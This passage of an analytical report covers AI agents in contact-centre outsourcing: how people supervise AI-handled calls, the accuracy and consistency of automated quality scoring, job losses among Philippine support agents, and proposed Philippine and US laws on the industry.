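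Mixed roles keep people's skills up and may produce the gain in ratings for other chats, if that gain is real, but they also slow intervention. They may become harder to sustain as automation spreads. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, reports that AI leaves support agents in South Africa with harder problems that take longer. An agent absorbed in one of these problems has less attention for an AI conversation on another screen.

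The experiment doesn't show which arrangement is better because Alibaba did not test specialists. It also lasted only 17 days, too short for anyone to lose skills or burn out. An outsourcer could run both arrangements side by side for a few months, or rotate people between them so that nobody spends every shift taking over failed conversations.

### How outsourcers staff the supervision

Sanas, the accent-conversion company in which Teleperformance has invested, now sells software for a specialist supervisor, who can watch up to four AI phone calls at once. According to Foroudian (2026), in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers*, the software alerts the supervisor when a call needs attention. She can listen in, privately guide the AI agent, or take over the call and later hand it back, whereas Taobao's support agents had to finish any chat they took over.

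A person can speak to only one caller at a time, so whether they can manage four calls depends on how often the AI agent needs help. The table gives the chances at any given moment, assuming that calls need help independently of one another.

| Share of call time that needs a person | At least one of four calls needs her | Two or more need her at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 1% |
| 10% | 34% | 5% |
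| 20% | 59% | 18% |
| 40% | 87% | 52% |

At Taobao, support agents handled about 40% of the exchanges in eligible chats. If a phone supervisor watching four AI-handled calls had to step in as often, at least two callers would need her at once more than half the time. The arrangement looks workable at 10%, but she would still spend a third of her shift dealing with one call while nobody watched the other three. Problems also tend to occur at the same time, for example when a client's payment system fails and every caller asks about it.

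Watching several conversations is demanding even when nothing goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a supervisor has to keep an accurate mental picture of a large and varied stream of information. Taobao's support agents could at least read back through a chat, but a supervisor who joins a phone call late has to catch up while the customer is talking.

In another design, a person helps the AI agent without taking over the conversation. ASAPP, a company that makes AI agents for customer service, describes this in its documentation *Human + AI*, where people give the AI agent guidance or approval while it keeps talking to the customer. ASAPP's *Precision and trust in every AI led customer interaction with GenerativeAgent* recommends having people check the AI agent's work at first, then involving them only when it needs help. This design could suit technical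 escalations, where the AI agent lacks a fact or permission that a person can supply. It seems less promising for a customer who is angry about talking to software.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research that found people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A support agent who approves dozens of proposed refunds an hour may soon stop examining them.

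TaskUs relies more on choosing in advance which contacts the AI agent handles and on reviewing the results afterwards. Joe Anderson, TaskUs's head of digital transformation, said in *Agentic CX, Real Results*, an episode of the podcast What's Up with Tech?, that the company sends contacts that need human judgement straight to people. Automatic safeguards monitor the AI agent's conversations, and staff regularly evaluate the results so that the company can adjust the software. These reviews can prevent a failure from recurring, but they come too late to help the customer who experienced it.

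The work at TaskUs is fairly specialised. When the company announced partnerships with two makers of AI agents in May 2025, its chief executive, Bryce Maddock, said "AI deployment specialists" would automate simple tasks and other staff would provide human support, according to KMWorld's *TaskUs to collaborate with Decagon and Regal to propel agentic AI*. He expected this to cut the cost of support by 25 to 50%. Teleperformance also offers clients a team of specialists around the world who evaluate AI systems, review their safety and oversee them in use.

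PITON-Global, which markets Philippine outsourcing to Western companies, describes a model in which AI does 80% of the work and Filipino "AI pilots" do the rest. The pilots take over when the software detects "sentiment red flags", among other triggers. This trigger is similar to the emotional alert that had the worst results at Taobao, so the model's success would depend on how early the software raises the flag.

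These accounts come from companies with something to sell, and none reports measurements like those in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that supervision is becoming a separate occupation, at least partly. Fusion CX's *Today’s Contact Centers Are Tomorrow’s AI Operations Centers* predicts that whole contact centres will become places where people monitor, correct and train AI. These jobs would replace only some of those that automation removes. If an AI agent takes over calls that kept 100 people busy and each supervisor watches four calls at once, the outsourcer needs 25 supervisors.

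### What a stronger AI agent would change

Alibaba's AI agent used a language model from 2024, and only 5.8% of chats were eligible for it. It finished 35% of those without a human taking over, or about 2% of all chats. LimeChat, by comparison, says its bots handle 70% of customer complaints. A test with a current model would probably produce a different mix of outcomes.

Technical escalations should fall most, since a stronger model can follow a customer who changes the subject and can handle less standard problems. More chats would then end without a human agent joining, and Taobao's customers rated such chats 0.858 points lower. A newer model may largely remove that drop if stiff, formulaic replies caused it, but if customers object to dealing with software at all, the drop would remain and affect many more of them.

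Anderson says TaskUs can be paid for each contact solved, and an outsourcer paid this way would have little financial reason to notice such a drop in ratings. Taobao's unescalated chats were solved as often as those that people handled, judging by repeat contacts, so an outsourcer would have earned the full price for them despite the poor ratings.

Anderson also advises companies to automate a type of question that makes up 40% of their contacts rather than one that makes up 2%, and to start with a small share of that traffic. If 40% of Taobao's chats had been eligible and their ratings had fallen by the same 0.412 points, the average rating across all chats would have dropped by 0.16 points. Ratings for the remaining chats would have had to rise by 0.27 points to offset this, three times the gain in the experiment.

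## Automated scoring of support conversations

Automated QA can score every conversation instead of a small sample, but it makes mistakes. In two tests on real calls, the best models answered 88% and 94% of yes-or-no questions correctly. That is accurate enough for comparing support agents over a month, but not for penalising one over a single call.

### From recording to coaching note

Suppose a customer phones because she has paid twice for one order. The support agent finds the second payment and promises a refund within five days. The customer says "okay, thanks" and hangs up.

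Speech recognition turns the recording into text. The system that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used made about one mistake for every nine words. Many such mistakes are harmless, but some change an amount or drop the word "not".

A language model then receives the transcript, a question from the rubric and the rules for answering it. One question in the study is whether the agent resolved the issue. For a yes, the agent must give a solution or a full explanation by the end of the call, and the customer must acknowledge it, for instance with "okay" or "thanks". The model lists the passages that bear on each rule, explains how they fit together, gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 and ends with yes or no.

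If a customer who paid twice calls to ask for a refund, an automated scoring system will probably mark her problem as resolved. The score for that call would be the same if the refund never arrived and she phoned again a week later, so a company that scores every call still has to track repeat contacts.

Two more prompts produce the coaching note, one for the agent's strengths and the other for areas to improve, each with a score from 0 to 100. The note might include praise for finding the payment quickly and advice to explain how the customer will know the refund has gone through.

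### What a sample of five contacts misses

In the earlier staffing example, 133 support agents handle 120,000 contacts a month, or about 900 each. Suppose one agent forgets to check the customer's identity in 10% of contacts, and a reviewer examines five of that agent's 900 at random. Each contact has a 90% chance of including the check, so the chance that the reviewer finds no failures is 0.9⁵, or 59%. There is also a 33% chance of finding exactly one failure, which would suggest a failure rate of 20%, twice the actual rate.

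Comparisons between agents are no more reliable. If a colleague forgets the check in 20% of her contacts, samples of five contacts each will show her as the worse of the two only about half the time, a tie 34% of the time, and the wrong order 17% of the time.

Reviewers are more likely to find failures if they choose long calls or complaints, but such a sample no longer shows how an agent usually performs. They could also review more contacts, but they would need about 29 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first agent's failures.

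At 15 minutes per review, checking five contacts a month for each of the 133 agents takes 166 hours, enough work for one or two reviewers. Reviewing all 120,000 contacts would take 30,000 hours and require 250 reviewers, almost twice the number of agents. Software is far cheaper. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human rating costs Salesforce roughly a hundred times as much as AI rating when the company evaluates its AI agent for phone calls.

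### How often the software is right

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues compared 18 language models with human reviewers. Three people answered each question independently, and the majority's answer counted as correct. The models gave that answer between 66% and 94% of the time, and 82% on average.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer test did not find better results. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,036 yes-or-no QA questions about real calls at Dialpad, a company that sells contact centre software. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 88%. The two tests used different questions, so the lower maximum does not mean that models have got worse. The 22 models were also fairly cheap. A stronger one might do better, but a company that scores every call would probably want a cheap one.

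Because most contacts are fine, 88% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The table uses the earlier example of a support agent with 900 contacts, 90 of them real failures, and assumes that the software is equally accurate on good and bad contacts.

| Accuracy | Real failures found | Good contacts marked as failures | Share of reported failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 162 | 69% |
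| 88% | 79 | 97 | 55% |
| 94% | 85 | 49 | 36% |
| 98% | 88 | 16 | 16% |

At 88% accuracy, more than half of the failures on the agent's record never happened. Even at 94%, a team leader who raised one with the agent would be wrong more than a third of the time, and the client would see a failure rate of 15% instead of the true 10%.

The monthly totals are much more useful than the individual verdicts. At 88% accuracy, an agent who really fails in 10% of contacts appears to fail in about 20%, and one who really fails in 20% appears to fail in about 27%. Both figures are too high, but with 900 contacts each, the agent who fails more often would almost always show the higher rate. The reviewer with five contacts got the order right only half the time. This advantage depends on the software making mistakes equally often for both agents.

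Confidence scores can help a company decide which automated verdicts to check. Nine of the models that Laskar and colleagues tested were "decision models", which pick from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. When three of the better ones gave their answer a probability of at least 90%, they were right 91 to 96% of the time on questions about service quality and required procedures. A company could accept these answers and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. Some of the accepted answers would still be wrong, and a support agent couldn't tell which.

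### How far human reviewers agree with each other

Accuracy in these figures means agreement with human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of calls would agree on 82% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

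In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. Their agreement with each other (kappa) was between 0.45 and 0.64, even after several rounds of training to make their ratings more consistent. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Conflict resolution is close to what a support agent does with an angry customer, though the conversations did not come from contact centres.

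Sayyad and colleagues found much less agreement among three people who rated 209 recordings of Salesforce's AI agent on eight measures of speech and sound quality. Their chance-corrected agreement was close to zero on every measure. This statistic understates how closely they agreed, because they gave most recordings high marks and their scores varied little. But they also used the scale differently, even though they had met beforehand to agree on standards. One rater's average for clarity of speech was 3.74 out of 5, and another's was 4.85. If two such reviewers each scored half of a team's agents, an agent's score would depend heavily on her reviewer.

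Software has the advantage that it can apply the same standard to everybody, but that standard may be odd. Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound. Human raters lowered their scores for audio clarity on all eight. The AI model didn't lower its clarity score on any of them, but it marked down the naturalness of the speech on four.

The gap between human and automated scores can also depend on the industry. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three people and two OpenAI models scored 242 conversations between customers and AI agents on ten measures. For retail conversations, the models mostly gave high scores on the same measures as a human rater did, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. For telecom conversations, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.59.

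Even the retail result is weaker than it looks, because one of the ten measures, the number of conversational turns, has much larger values than the others and raises the correlation. Using ranks instead of raw values lowers it to between 0.54 and 0.62. These figures also compare averages over many conversations, so they do not show whether people and software would identify the same bad call.

The largest disagreement was about safety. One measure was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan, that the AI agent carried out only after the customer had confirmed. In telecom, the human raters put it at 79 to 100%, and the two models at about 20%. A higher score means safer behaviour by the paper's own definition, so the humans were more lenient, although Singh and colleagues describe them as stricter. The researchers suspect that the models misread cases in which the AI agent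 correctly passed a risky request to a person. If so, clearer instructions might remove much of the gap. On other measures, the human raters disagreed with one another. For one set of telecom conversations, their average counts of the turns needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

Singh and colleagues work at Sprinklr, which sells customer service software, and the models they used date from 2025. A current model may well do better on telecom calls. But when trained people cannot agree on how many turns a recovery took, there is no clear answer to score even a better model against.

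### Details that should not change the verdict

If the software's mistakes affect some support agents more than others, scoring more calls will not average them out. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, working at Observe.AI, which sells automated QA, tested for this by making several versions of each of 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries, changing details that should not affect the result. Some versions changed a name from "John" to "Sathya" or had the agent mention that her screen reader was slow. Others kept the conversation the same but added a header giving the agent's past scores, earlier coaching notes or job title. Others made the agent more polite, formal or sympathetic.

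Each of the 18 models then scored the versions. The flip rate is the share of pairs of versions in which the verdict switched between yes and no. Averaged over all the changes, it ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The next table shows the flip rate for some of the changes, averaged over all models.

| What differed between the versions | Flip rate |
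|---|---|
| Nothing: the model scored the same transcript again | 3.8% |
| Agent's name, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Agent's name and pronouns, suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| How polite the agent was | 6.9% |
| How much empathy the agent expressed | 7.9% |
| Agent's past QA scores | 9.0% |
| Customer's status, such as VIP or likely to cancel | 9.6% |
| Agent's name and expressions, suggesting another ethnicity | 9.7% |
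| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4% |

Earlier coaching notes had by far the largest effect, and they affected more calls than the 16.4% flip rate suggests. The notes came in five versions, from high praise to sharp criticism, which makes ten pairs. Four of the ten pairs flip if one version gets a different verdict from the other four, and six flip if the versions split two against three. Between 27% and 41% of calls therefore got a mixture of yes and no, depending only on what an earlier note had said about the agent.

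The notes also affected the score for areas to improve, which differed by an average of 26 points out of 100 between versions of the same call. If an agent's file says he lacks empathy, the software may keep rating him that way and adding new notes to the file that say the same. A simple remedy is to withhold old notes and scores, since the software does not need them to assess a new call.

The evidence of prejudice is weaker, because a flipped verdict shows that the software was inconsistent but not which verdict was right or which group was treated worse. If women lost a point on some calls and gained one on as many others, their average would not change. Some borderline calls may also flip after almost any change to the text. In a smaller test on artificial transcripts, irrelevant facts such as the weather changed 6.9% of verdicts, while changing the agent's gender changed 6.4%. Much of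 the effect of changing a name may therefore be due to instability.

Adding expressions to suggest an ethnicity raised the flip rate from 6.0% to 9.7%, but some of the added remarks could legitimately affect a verdict. In one published example, the version meant to sound white has the agent tell a customer who has been scammed that such stories are "a dime a dozen", which a human reviewer might well mark down as dismissive. Another language model had checked that the altered transcripts kept their meaning, and people who checked the result approved about 98% of those with added expressions, but keeping the meaning does not guarantee that a remark is equally professional.

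Scoring the same call twice will not show an outsourcer whether irrelevant details affect a model's verdicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same verdict when it rescored an unchanged transcript, but it changed 10.6% of its verdicts when irrelevant details changed. Accuracy is not a reliable guide either. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were about equally accurate (81% and 79%), but GPT-5 mini changed 6.3% of its verdicts when irrelevant details changed, while GPT-4o mini changed 10.9%.

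Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues instructed eight of them to ignore identity, past performance and style, the flip rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The largest fall was 4.2 points, and one model's rate rose slightly. Removing names and headers before scoring would probably help more, although the person's way of talking would remain.

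The study also doesn't measure the effect of speech recognition errors, which could matter a good deal in the Philippines and India. All versions of a call came from the same transcript, so any errors were the same in each. If the software misses more words in some accents than in others, agents with those accents will have less complete transcripts. One of the fairness instructions tells the model to answer "no" when it finds no explicit evidence, so an agent who greeted the customer properly could fail because the software did not recognise the greeting. An outsourcer could check for this by having people transcribe a few hundred calls and comparing the software's error rates for different agents.

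### The work left for QA reviewers and team leaders

QA was among the roles most affected by AI, along with customer service and data entry, in a survey of 60 companies by the Philippine industry association IBPAP, according to Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat*. "Affected" could mean that companies cut these jobs or changed them. Only 10% of the companies had fully adopted AI. Teleperformance's savings programme, which covers quality checks and supervision, is a clearer sign that some of the jobs will disappear.

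Part of the remaining work is writing criteria precise enough for software. An experienced reviewer knows what "matched the customer's tone" means and makes allowances when the customer is shouting, but a language model needs those allowances in writing. The rubric in Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' study, for example, includes a rule that agents may stay calm with a frustrated customer. Reviewers also have to decide how to handle questions that do not apply. Adding "not applicable" as an answer may not be enough. In another of Laskar and colleagues' tests, the models had to match a customer's request to a list, and eight of the nine decision models recognised at most 27% of the requests that matched nothing on the list.

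Contact centres also need to check the scoring software. Two reviewers could mark 200 contacts a month without seeing the software's verdicts, which would measure an accuracy of about 94% to within 3 or 4 percentage points. They should also check a separate sample of reported failures, because these can cost an agent money, and repeat the checks whenever the model changes. When Sayyad and colleagues replaced one of Google's Gemini models with another, scores on several measures fell well below the human raters' scores, although the new model ranked recordings about as well as the old one. A similar change in a contact centre could lower every agent's marks overnight, even if nobody was working differently.

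Reviewing appeals could take more time than reviewing the old samples did. At 94% accuracy, each of the 133 agents in the example gets about 49 false failures a month on one question, or nearly 6,500 for the whole team. If the rubric has ten such questions and agents appeal against one false failure in twenty, reviewers receive about 3,200 appeals. At 5 minutes each, these take 270 hours, compared with 166 hours for the samples of five. A company that wants to save on QA staff therefore has a reason to make appeals difficult. It would do better to stop penalising agents for single verdicts, so that they have less to appeal against.

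Team leaders gain the most from complete records. A team leader who sees five of an agent's contacts can discuss what went wrong in one of them, but with 900 she may notice that he handles refunds well and regularly forgets to explain delivery delays. She can then play him three or four of the calls, though she still has to listen to them first because the scoring system will wrongly flag some failures. A company might also use the time saved by automatic notes to give each team leader more agents to coach, which would leave her less time to talk with each one about problems.

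The growth of AI agents gives QA reviewers some job protection, because the agents' conversations also need checking, and staff at TaskUs already do this work. None of these sources counts QA staff before and after automation, so the net effect on their jobs is uncertain.

### Being scored on every call

Support agents have long been monitored through recorded calls and timed breaks, but automated QA makes any given conversation more likely to be evaluated. When reviewers check only five of an agent's 900 contacts, a bad afternoon can pass without consequences, but automated QA puts it on record.

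Some agents may prefer to have every call scored. With a sample of five, one unlucky call makes up a fifth of the month's result, and an agent who does good work all month may get no credit for it. Full scoring also makes it harder for a reviewer to pick the worst calls of an agent they dislike.

Other workers will feel that they can never relax, especially if the score appears as soon as they hang up. Mylene Cabalona, who leads the Philippine labour association BIEN, told Context that companies summarily dismiss workers when a client thinks they are not meeting its targets. An incorrect failing score matters much more in such a workplace than in one where scores only guide coaching.

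Constant scoring may also change how agents talk. An agent who knows that software will check every call for empathy has good reason to tell every customer how frustrating the situation must be, even a customer who only wants a tracking number. Scores would rise, but customers would find the service slightly more tiresome. The company could notice this in customer ratings, provided it doesn't treat the rising scores as proof of better service.

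The accuracy and fairness tests scored transcripts and recordings, so they provide no evidence about agents' stress. An outsourcer could measure that stress by introducing full scoring one team at a time, in random order, and comparing resignations and sick leave. It could also test whether agents mind the scoring less when only they and their team leader see the results.

### Data protection law in the Philippines and India

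The Philippine Data Privacy Act of 2012 gives people a right to information about automated processing when it is likely to be the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects them. Its implementing rules forbid basing a decision with legal effects only on automated processing, unless the person consents. They also require the employer to notify the National Privacy Commission when automated processing becomes the sole basis for significant decisions.

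The word "sole" leaves a large gap. If a team leader approves the software's score before it reduces an agent's bonus, the employer can argue that a person made the decision, even if she approved fifty scores in ten minutes. Consent also gives little protection to an agent who needs the job.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets employers process personal data for employment purposes without consent, and it contains no general right to refuse an automated decision. An employer that uses personal data to make a decision that affects someone must ensure the data are complete, accurate and consistent, which is a hard standard to meet with software that gets one answer in ten wrong. However, the Act's rights to see and correct personal data apply mainly to data processed with consent, so a support agent may struggle to use them to challenge a score. Rules the government published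 in November 2025 postponed most of these duties until May 2027.

In both countries, agents therefore rely mostly on their employer's own appeals process for protection in practice. A useful process would show the agent the part of the conversation that led to each failed question and let someone other than the team leader who approved the score decide the appeal.

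## Lost contracts and proposed laws: job security for Philippine agents

In spring 2026 the American outsourcer TTEC suspended and dismissed support agents in the Philippines who had been working for Verizon, a US telecoms company. The labour association BIEN estimates that the cuts affected at least 1,500 people in Iloilo, Cebu and Novaliches, a district of Metro Manila, according to Castor's *‘MASS JOB CUTS’: BPO workers seek DOLE probe into TTEC layoffs*. That would be about one in fifteen of TTEC's employees in the country, who number more than 23,000 according to *BPO company’s layoffs, rights violations should be probed* (2026), a statement by the labour rights group CTUHR.

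Ammachchi reports that former employees allege Verizon ended its contract and TTEC left 1,500 people without assignments. The testimonies BIEN collected from more than 200 workers describe more varied circumstances. Some workers had no assignment, some had lost their jobs over alleged misconduct, and some said managers had pressed them to resign.

### Two accounts of the TTEC cuts

Judilla reports in *BPO Workers File Illegal Dismissal Complaint Against Company in Iloilo* that dismissed agents said TTEC had accused them of "survey manipulation". They had booked customers into Verizon's shops during calls, allegedly too often. Customers with appointments were less likely to complete the survey after the call, so unhappy ones might never give a low score. The agents said their workplace had encouraged or tolerated the bookings and that they did not know the practice could break a rule. TTEC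 cited totals ranging from a few appointments to more than forty and called all of them excessive.

TTEC suspended many of them for 30 days and then dismissed them. Coaches, team leaders and operations managers lost their jobs too. CTUHR blames TTEC, saying Verizon had discovered that the company organised the manipulation to earn better rankings and bonuses. More than 60 agents in Iloilo took their cases to the National Labor Relations Commission, which hears dismissal disputes.

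TTEC's spokeswoman, Meredith Matthews, said more generally that the company adjusts its workforce as clients' needs change, looks for other work for the people affected "whenever possible" and follows the law, according to Castor's *TTEC calls Philippine layoffs ‘need-based’ as workers push back*.

Neither side links the losses to AI. BIEN told Judilla that other outsourcers serving Verizon were also cutting staff, which a dispute over TTEC's surveys would not explain. Verizon may have been ordering less work overall, whether because it was automating calls, moving them to another country or saving money in some other way.

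The official reason for a dismissal can affect both a worker's severance pay and their chances of finding another job. Under the Philippine Labor Code, an employer that makes people redundant must give them and the labour department a month's notice and pay at least one month's wages for each year of service. People dismissed for serious misconduct generally get no such payment. One of the agents Judilla interviewed had worked at TTEC for five years, so the difference for him would be at least five months' pay. Others said a "fraud" flag on their records was holding up their applications to other companies.

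### How floating status hides job losses

Some of TTEC's agents were on "floating status". The 1974 Labor Code lets an employer suspend its operations for up to six months without ending anyone's employment. Outsourcers use this rule when a client leaves or orders less work. The agents remain employees but have no work and usually no pay. Within the six months, the employer has to give them work again or formally end their employment.

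The rule can help workers if their employer soon finds them another client. If a company the size of TTEC, with 23,000 employees, lost staff at TaskUs's rate, it would have about 500 vacancies a month and could place 1,500 people in three months. But the vacancies may be in another city or require other skills. BIEN has complained about both forced transfers to distant sites and floating status with no end date.

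Floating status also keeps job losses out of layoff counts. Suppose a client cancels a contract staffed by 1,000 agents, and the outsourcer puts all of them on floating status. Over six months it finds new assignments for 400. Another 450 resign because they cannot manage without pay, and the outsourcer makes the last 150 redundant. The company has lost 600 people because of the cancelled contract, but its redundancy records show only 150, six months after the cancellation. The 450 who resign may still appear in its headcount until they leave.

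Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, Ammachchi reports, because announcements can attract regulators' attention. Foreign documents sometimes reveal them. In June 2026 the American outsourcer Conduent notified the state of Nevada, under a US law on mass layoffs, that a "change in business needs" was ending some customer service work. According to its *Notice as Required by the Worker Adjustment & Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* (2026), services from Pasay City, in Metro Manila, would stop on 31 July, four weeks before those from the United States. Since the work was ending in both countries, the client was not just moving it from the Philippines to the United States. Automation is one possible reason, but the phrase "business needs" is too vague to confirm it.

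Other cases have causes unrelated to AI. Robles reports in *Cebu BPO Workers Face Unpaid Floating Status After Quake, Typhoon* that more than 400 employees of the Indian company Wipro in Cebu faced up to six months of unpaid floating status in late 2025, soon after an earthquake and a typhoon. According to Ammachchi, the stated reason was poor performance.

The most direct claim about AI comes from John Kyle Enero, BIEN's vice president for the Visayas, the central islands. He said BIEN had documented AI adoption plans that led to temporary layoffs through floating status (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*). This is plausible, since an outsourcer that needs fewer agents would have the same reason to use floating status whether the client left or automated. But Enero named no companies and gave no numbers, so the claim is hard to check.

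### What support agents think of AI

Paul Catacutan Aquino, a support agent in Davao City, answers emails and chats about subscriptions, bills and technical problems. He told Guanzon that AI helps him write replies, summarise information and find possible solutions, and he called anything that makes the work easier "a big help". Guanzon also reports that AI helps agents improve their grammar and cope with heavy workloads. This supports the idea that AI gives people writing in a second language help that Taobao's agents did not need.

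Aquino also expects many workers to be affected or lose their jobs if companies keep giving human tasks to AI. He thinks companies will still need people because software cannot handle every problem and sometimes makes mistakes. These views are compatible because a tool that helps agents now can also reduce the number of agents their employer needs later.

Enero thinks AI threatens agents' job security more than anything else. He also complained that agents, who are used to constant training, may get higher targets instead of higher salaries for learning new skills. Under an hourly contract, the client gets most of the saving from faster work, so an outsourcer that wanted to share it with its agents would first have to negotiate a higher price. Enero also said that rigid pass-or-fail automated scoring adds pressure and can reduce bonuses.

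Xavier Eric Manalastas of ICT Davao, a local technology industry group, is more optimistic. He told Guanzon that people who know how to use AI will have better jobs, and that companies should train workers instead of laying them off. AI skills may get an individual agent a better job, but it does not follow that all agents will get one, because training does not create more customer contacts.

A few interviews cannot show how common these opinions are. Labour associations hear mostly from workers with grievances, but agents may also fear the consequences of speaking openly. Enero's employer, Azpired, dismissed him in August 2026. CTUHR's *Kyle Enero dismissal attacks BPO workers’ right to organize* (2026) calls the dismissal retaliation for his work with BIEN.

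### The proposed Magna Carta for BPO workers

Bills in both chambers of the Philippine Congress would give outsourcing workers special protections. The left-wing Makabayan bloc proposed House Bill 5166, the Magna Carta for BPO Workers, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine lawmakers refile Magna Carta to protect BPO workers*. Senate Bill 1493 closely resembles the House bill, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld.

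The House bill would strengthen the right to organise and ban training bonds, which make employees pay if they leave soon after training. It would also give workers' representatives a place on official bodies that set labour policy, according to Action Network's *Petition of Support for the Passage of the Magna Carta*. Under the Senate bill, agents would become regular employees within six months, and employers would have to suspend work during typhoons and other disasters, according to SunStar's *Bill pushes P36K entry wage, hazard rules for BPO staff*.

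Both bills would also set an entry-level wage of 36,000 pesos a month, or about $610. The jobs in the AI interview experiment paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos in 2025, so starting pay would rise by at least 44%. If first-line agents account for half of an outsourcer's payroll, and payroll takes 66% of revenue, as it does at TaskUs, a 44% rise would cost about 15% of revenue, which is more than Teleperformance's profit margin. Outsourcers would have to charge clients more, giving them a stronger reason to try an AI agent first. The wage would greatly help the agents who kept their jobs, but it might well reduce the number of entry-level jobs.

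A House committee's later version, known as the substitute bill, drops the 36,000-peso wage and requires only the minimum wage, which employers already have to pay, but it limits floating status. The legal aid group SALIGAN (2026) supports that limit but wants the committee to restore the living wage. The limit would probably cost a large outsourcer much less than the wage increase, because normal turnover opens many positions for agents without a client. The limit would be harder on a small company with one or two clients.

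BIEN and the international union federation UNI support the Magna Carta. The industry association IBPAP said only that it was reviewing the Senate bill and consulting its members and others. BIEN's secretary-general, Renso Bajala, warned at the time that legislators might delay or dilute the proposals, and the substitute bill has since proved him partly right.

A Senate committee discussed its Magna Carta bill on 21 January 2026, according to UNTV News' *Senate move to bolster safeguards for BPO workforce* (2026), but the bill had still not passed in July. That month unions won a subcommittee for the industry on a national council where government, employers and workers discuss labour policy. According to a union statement in SunStar's *UNITED BPO welcomes creation of NTIPC BPO subcommittee*, workers will not wait for a law before seeking protection. In *New Philippine BPO Subcommittee Signals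 Shift From Reactive HR to Institutional Dialogue*, the outsourcer Unity Communications expects unions to ask for rules on how companies introduce AI. In October BIEN lobbied for a separate bill against floating status.

Philippine law can require outsourcers to treat their agents better when a contract ends, but it cannot force American clients to renew. Proposals in the United States directly target that decision.

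### Two American plans to bring calls home

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, published its own proposals in March 2026 in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring*.

| | Keep Call Centers in America bill | FCC proposals |
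|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Employers in general | Phone, cable and satellite TV companies, including their internet services |
| Location of the agent | Disclosed at the start of the contact | Disclosed during the contact |
| Use of AI | Disclosed to the customer | No disclosure duty in the FCC's summary |
| Right to a transfer | From a foreign agent or AI to a person in the US | From a foreign agent to a person in the US |
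| Work sent abroad | 120 days' notice, a public list of companies, and loss of federal grants and guaranteed loans | A cap on calls handled abroad, possibly 30% |
| Status | In committee | Under consideration, no final rule |

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the bill's disclosure and transfer rules. Companies would have to certify their compliance every year, according to Congress.wiki. The FCC also wants foreign agents to be proficient in spoken and written "American Standard English", including tone and idioms. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026) notes that the FCC has not decided whether to test each agent or judge a workforce as a whole. Another proposal would keep calls involving certain sensitive information in the United States.

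Neither plan looks close to taking effect. The Senate bill went to committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* records no activity since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Philippine ambassador in Washington has asked members of Congress to exempt his country, while IBPAP saw no clear path to a vote, according to TechPilipinas. Cahill's *FCC Seeks to Regulate Use of Offshore Call Centers* reports that the FCC asked for comments by 26 May and replies by 22 June, although some companies wanted more time. In November The Straits Times still described the FCC's plans as proposals.

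### Arguments over the American plans

Supporters want to protect American jobs and spare customers from frustrating calls. Gallego argues that customers with a problem deserve to reach a person in the United States, not software, according to *Senator Justice, Senator Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Act* (Office of Senator Jim Justice, 2025). FCC chairman Brendan Carr adds that offshoring creates security risks. The FCC cites a case in which workers at AT&T's call centres in three foreign countries sold customer information that criminals used to unlock stolen phones.

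The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, objects that the FCC has not shown that foreign call centres are worse than American ones (Crenshaw, 2026, *FCC Call Center Comments Filed*). It has a point, because the satisfaction surveys that the FCC cites show that customers dislike telecoms companies' call centres but do not separate foreign centres from domestic ones. Individual complaints about language are more specific, but they cannot show how often the problem occurs. The Chamber says many companies find their overseas centres at least as good at solving problems, but it gives no figures. Companies that send similar calls to American and foreign centres could settle this by publishing the repeat-contact rates for each.

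The Chamber also expects longer waits. A customer who asks for a transfer joins a second queue and may have to explain the problem again, and companies would need more American staff to take these calls. IBPAP and two American business groups made a similar argument about the cap in a joint filing, saying that companies route calls by skill and availability, so a geographic limit would raise costs and could make service worse, according to GMA Network. Nasscom, the Indian trade association, complained that vague wording could lead to inconsistent enforcement, according to *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules* (Larkin, 2026).

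The FCC's proposed rules also face a legal objection. The FCC relies partly on its power to forbid "unjust or unreasonable" practices by telecoms companies. The Chamber argues that this power covers practices related to setting prices, not the choice of where to employ people. A court might have to decide, which would prolong the uncertainty even if the FCC adopted the rules.

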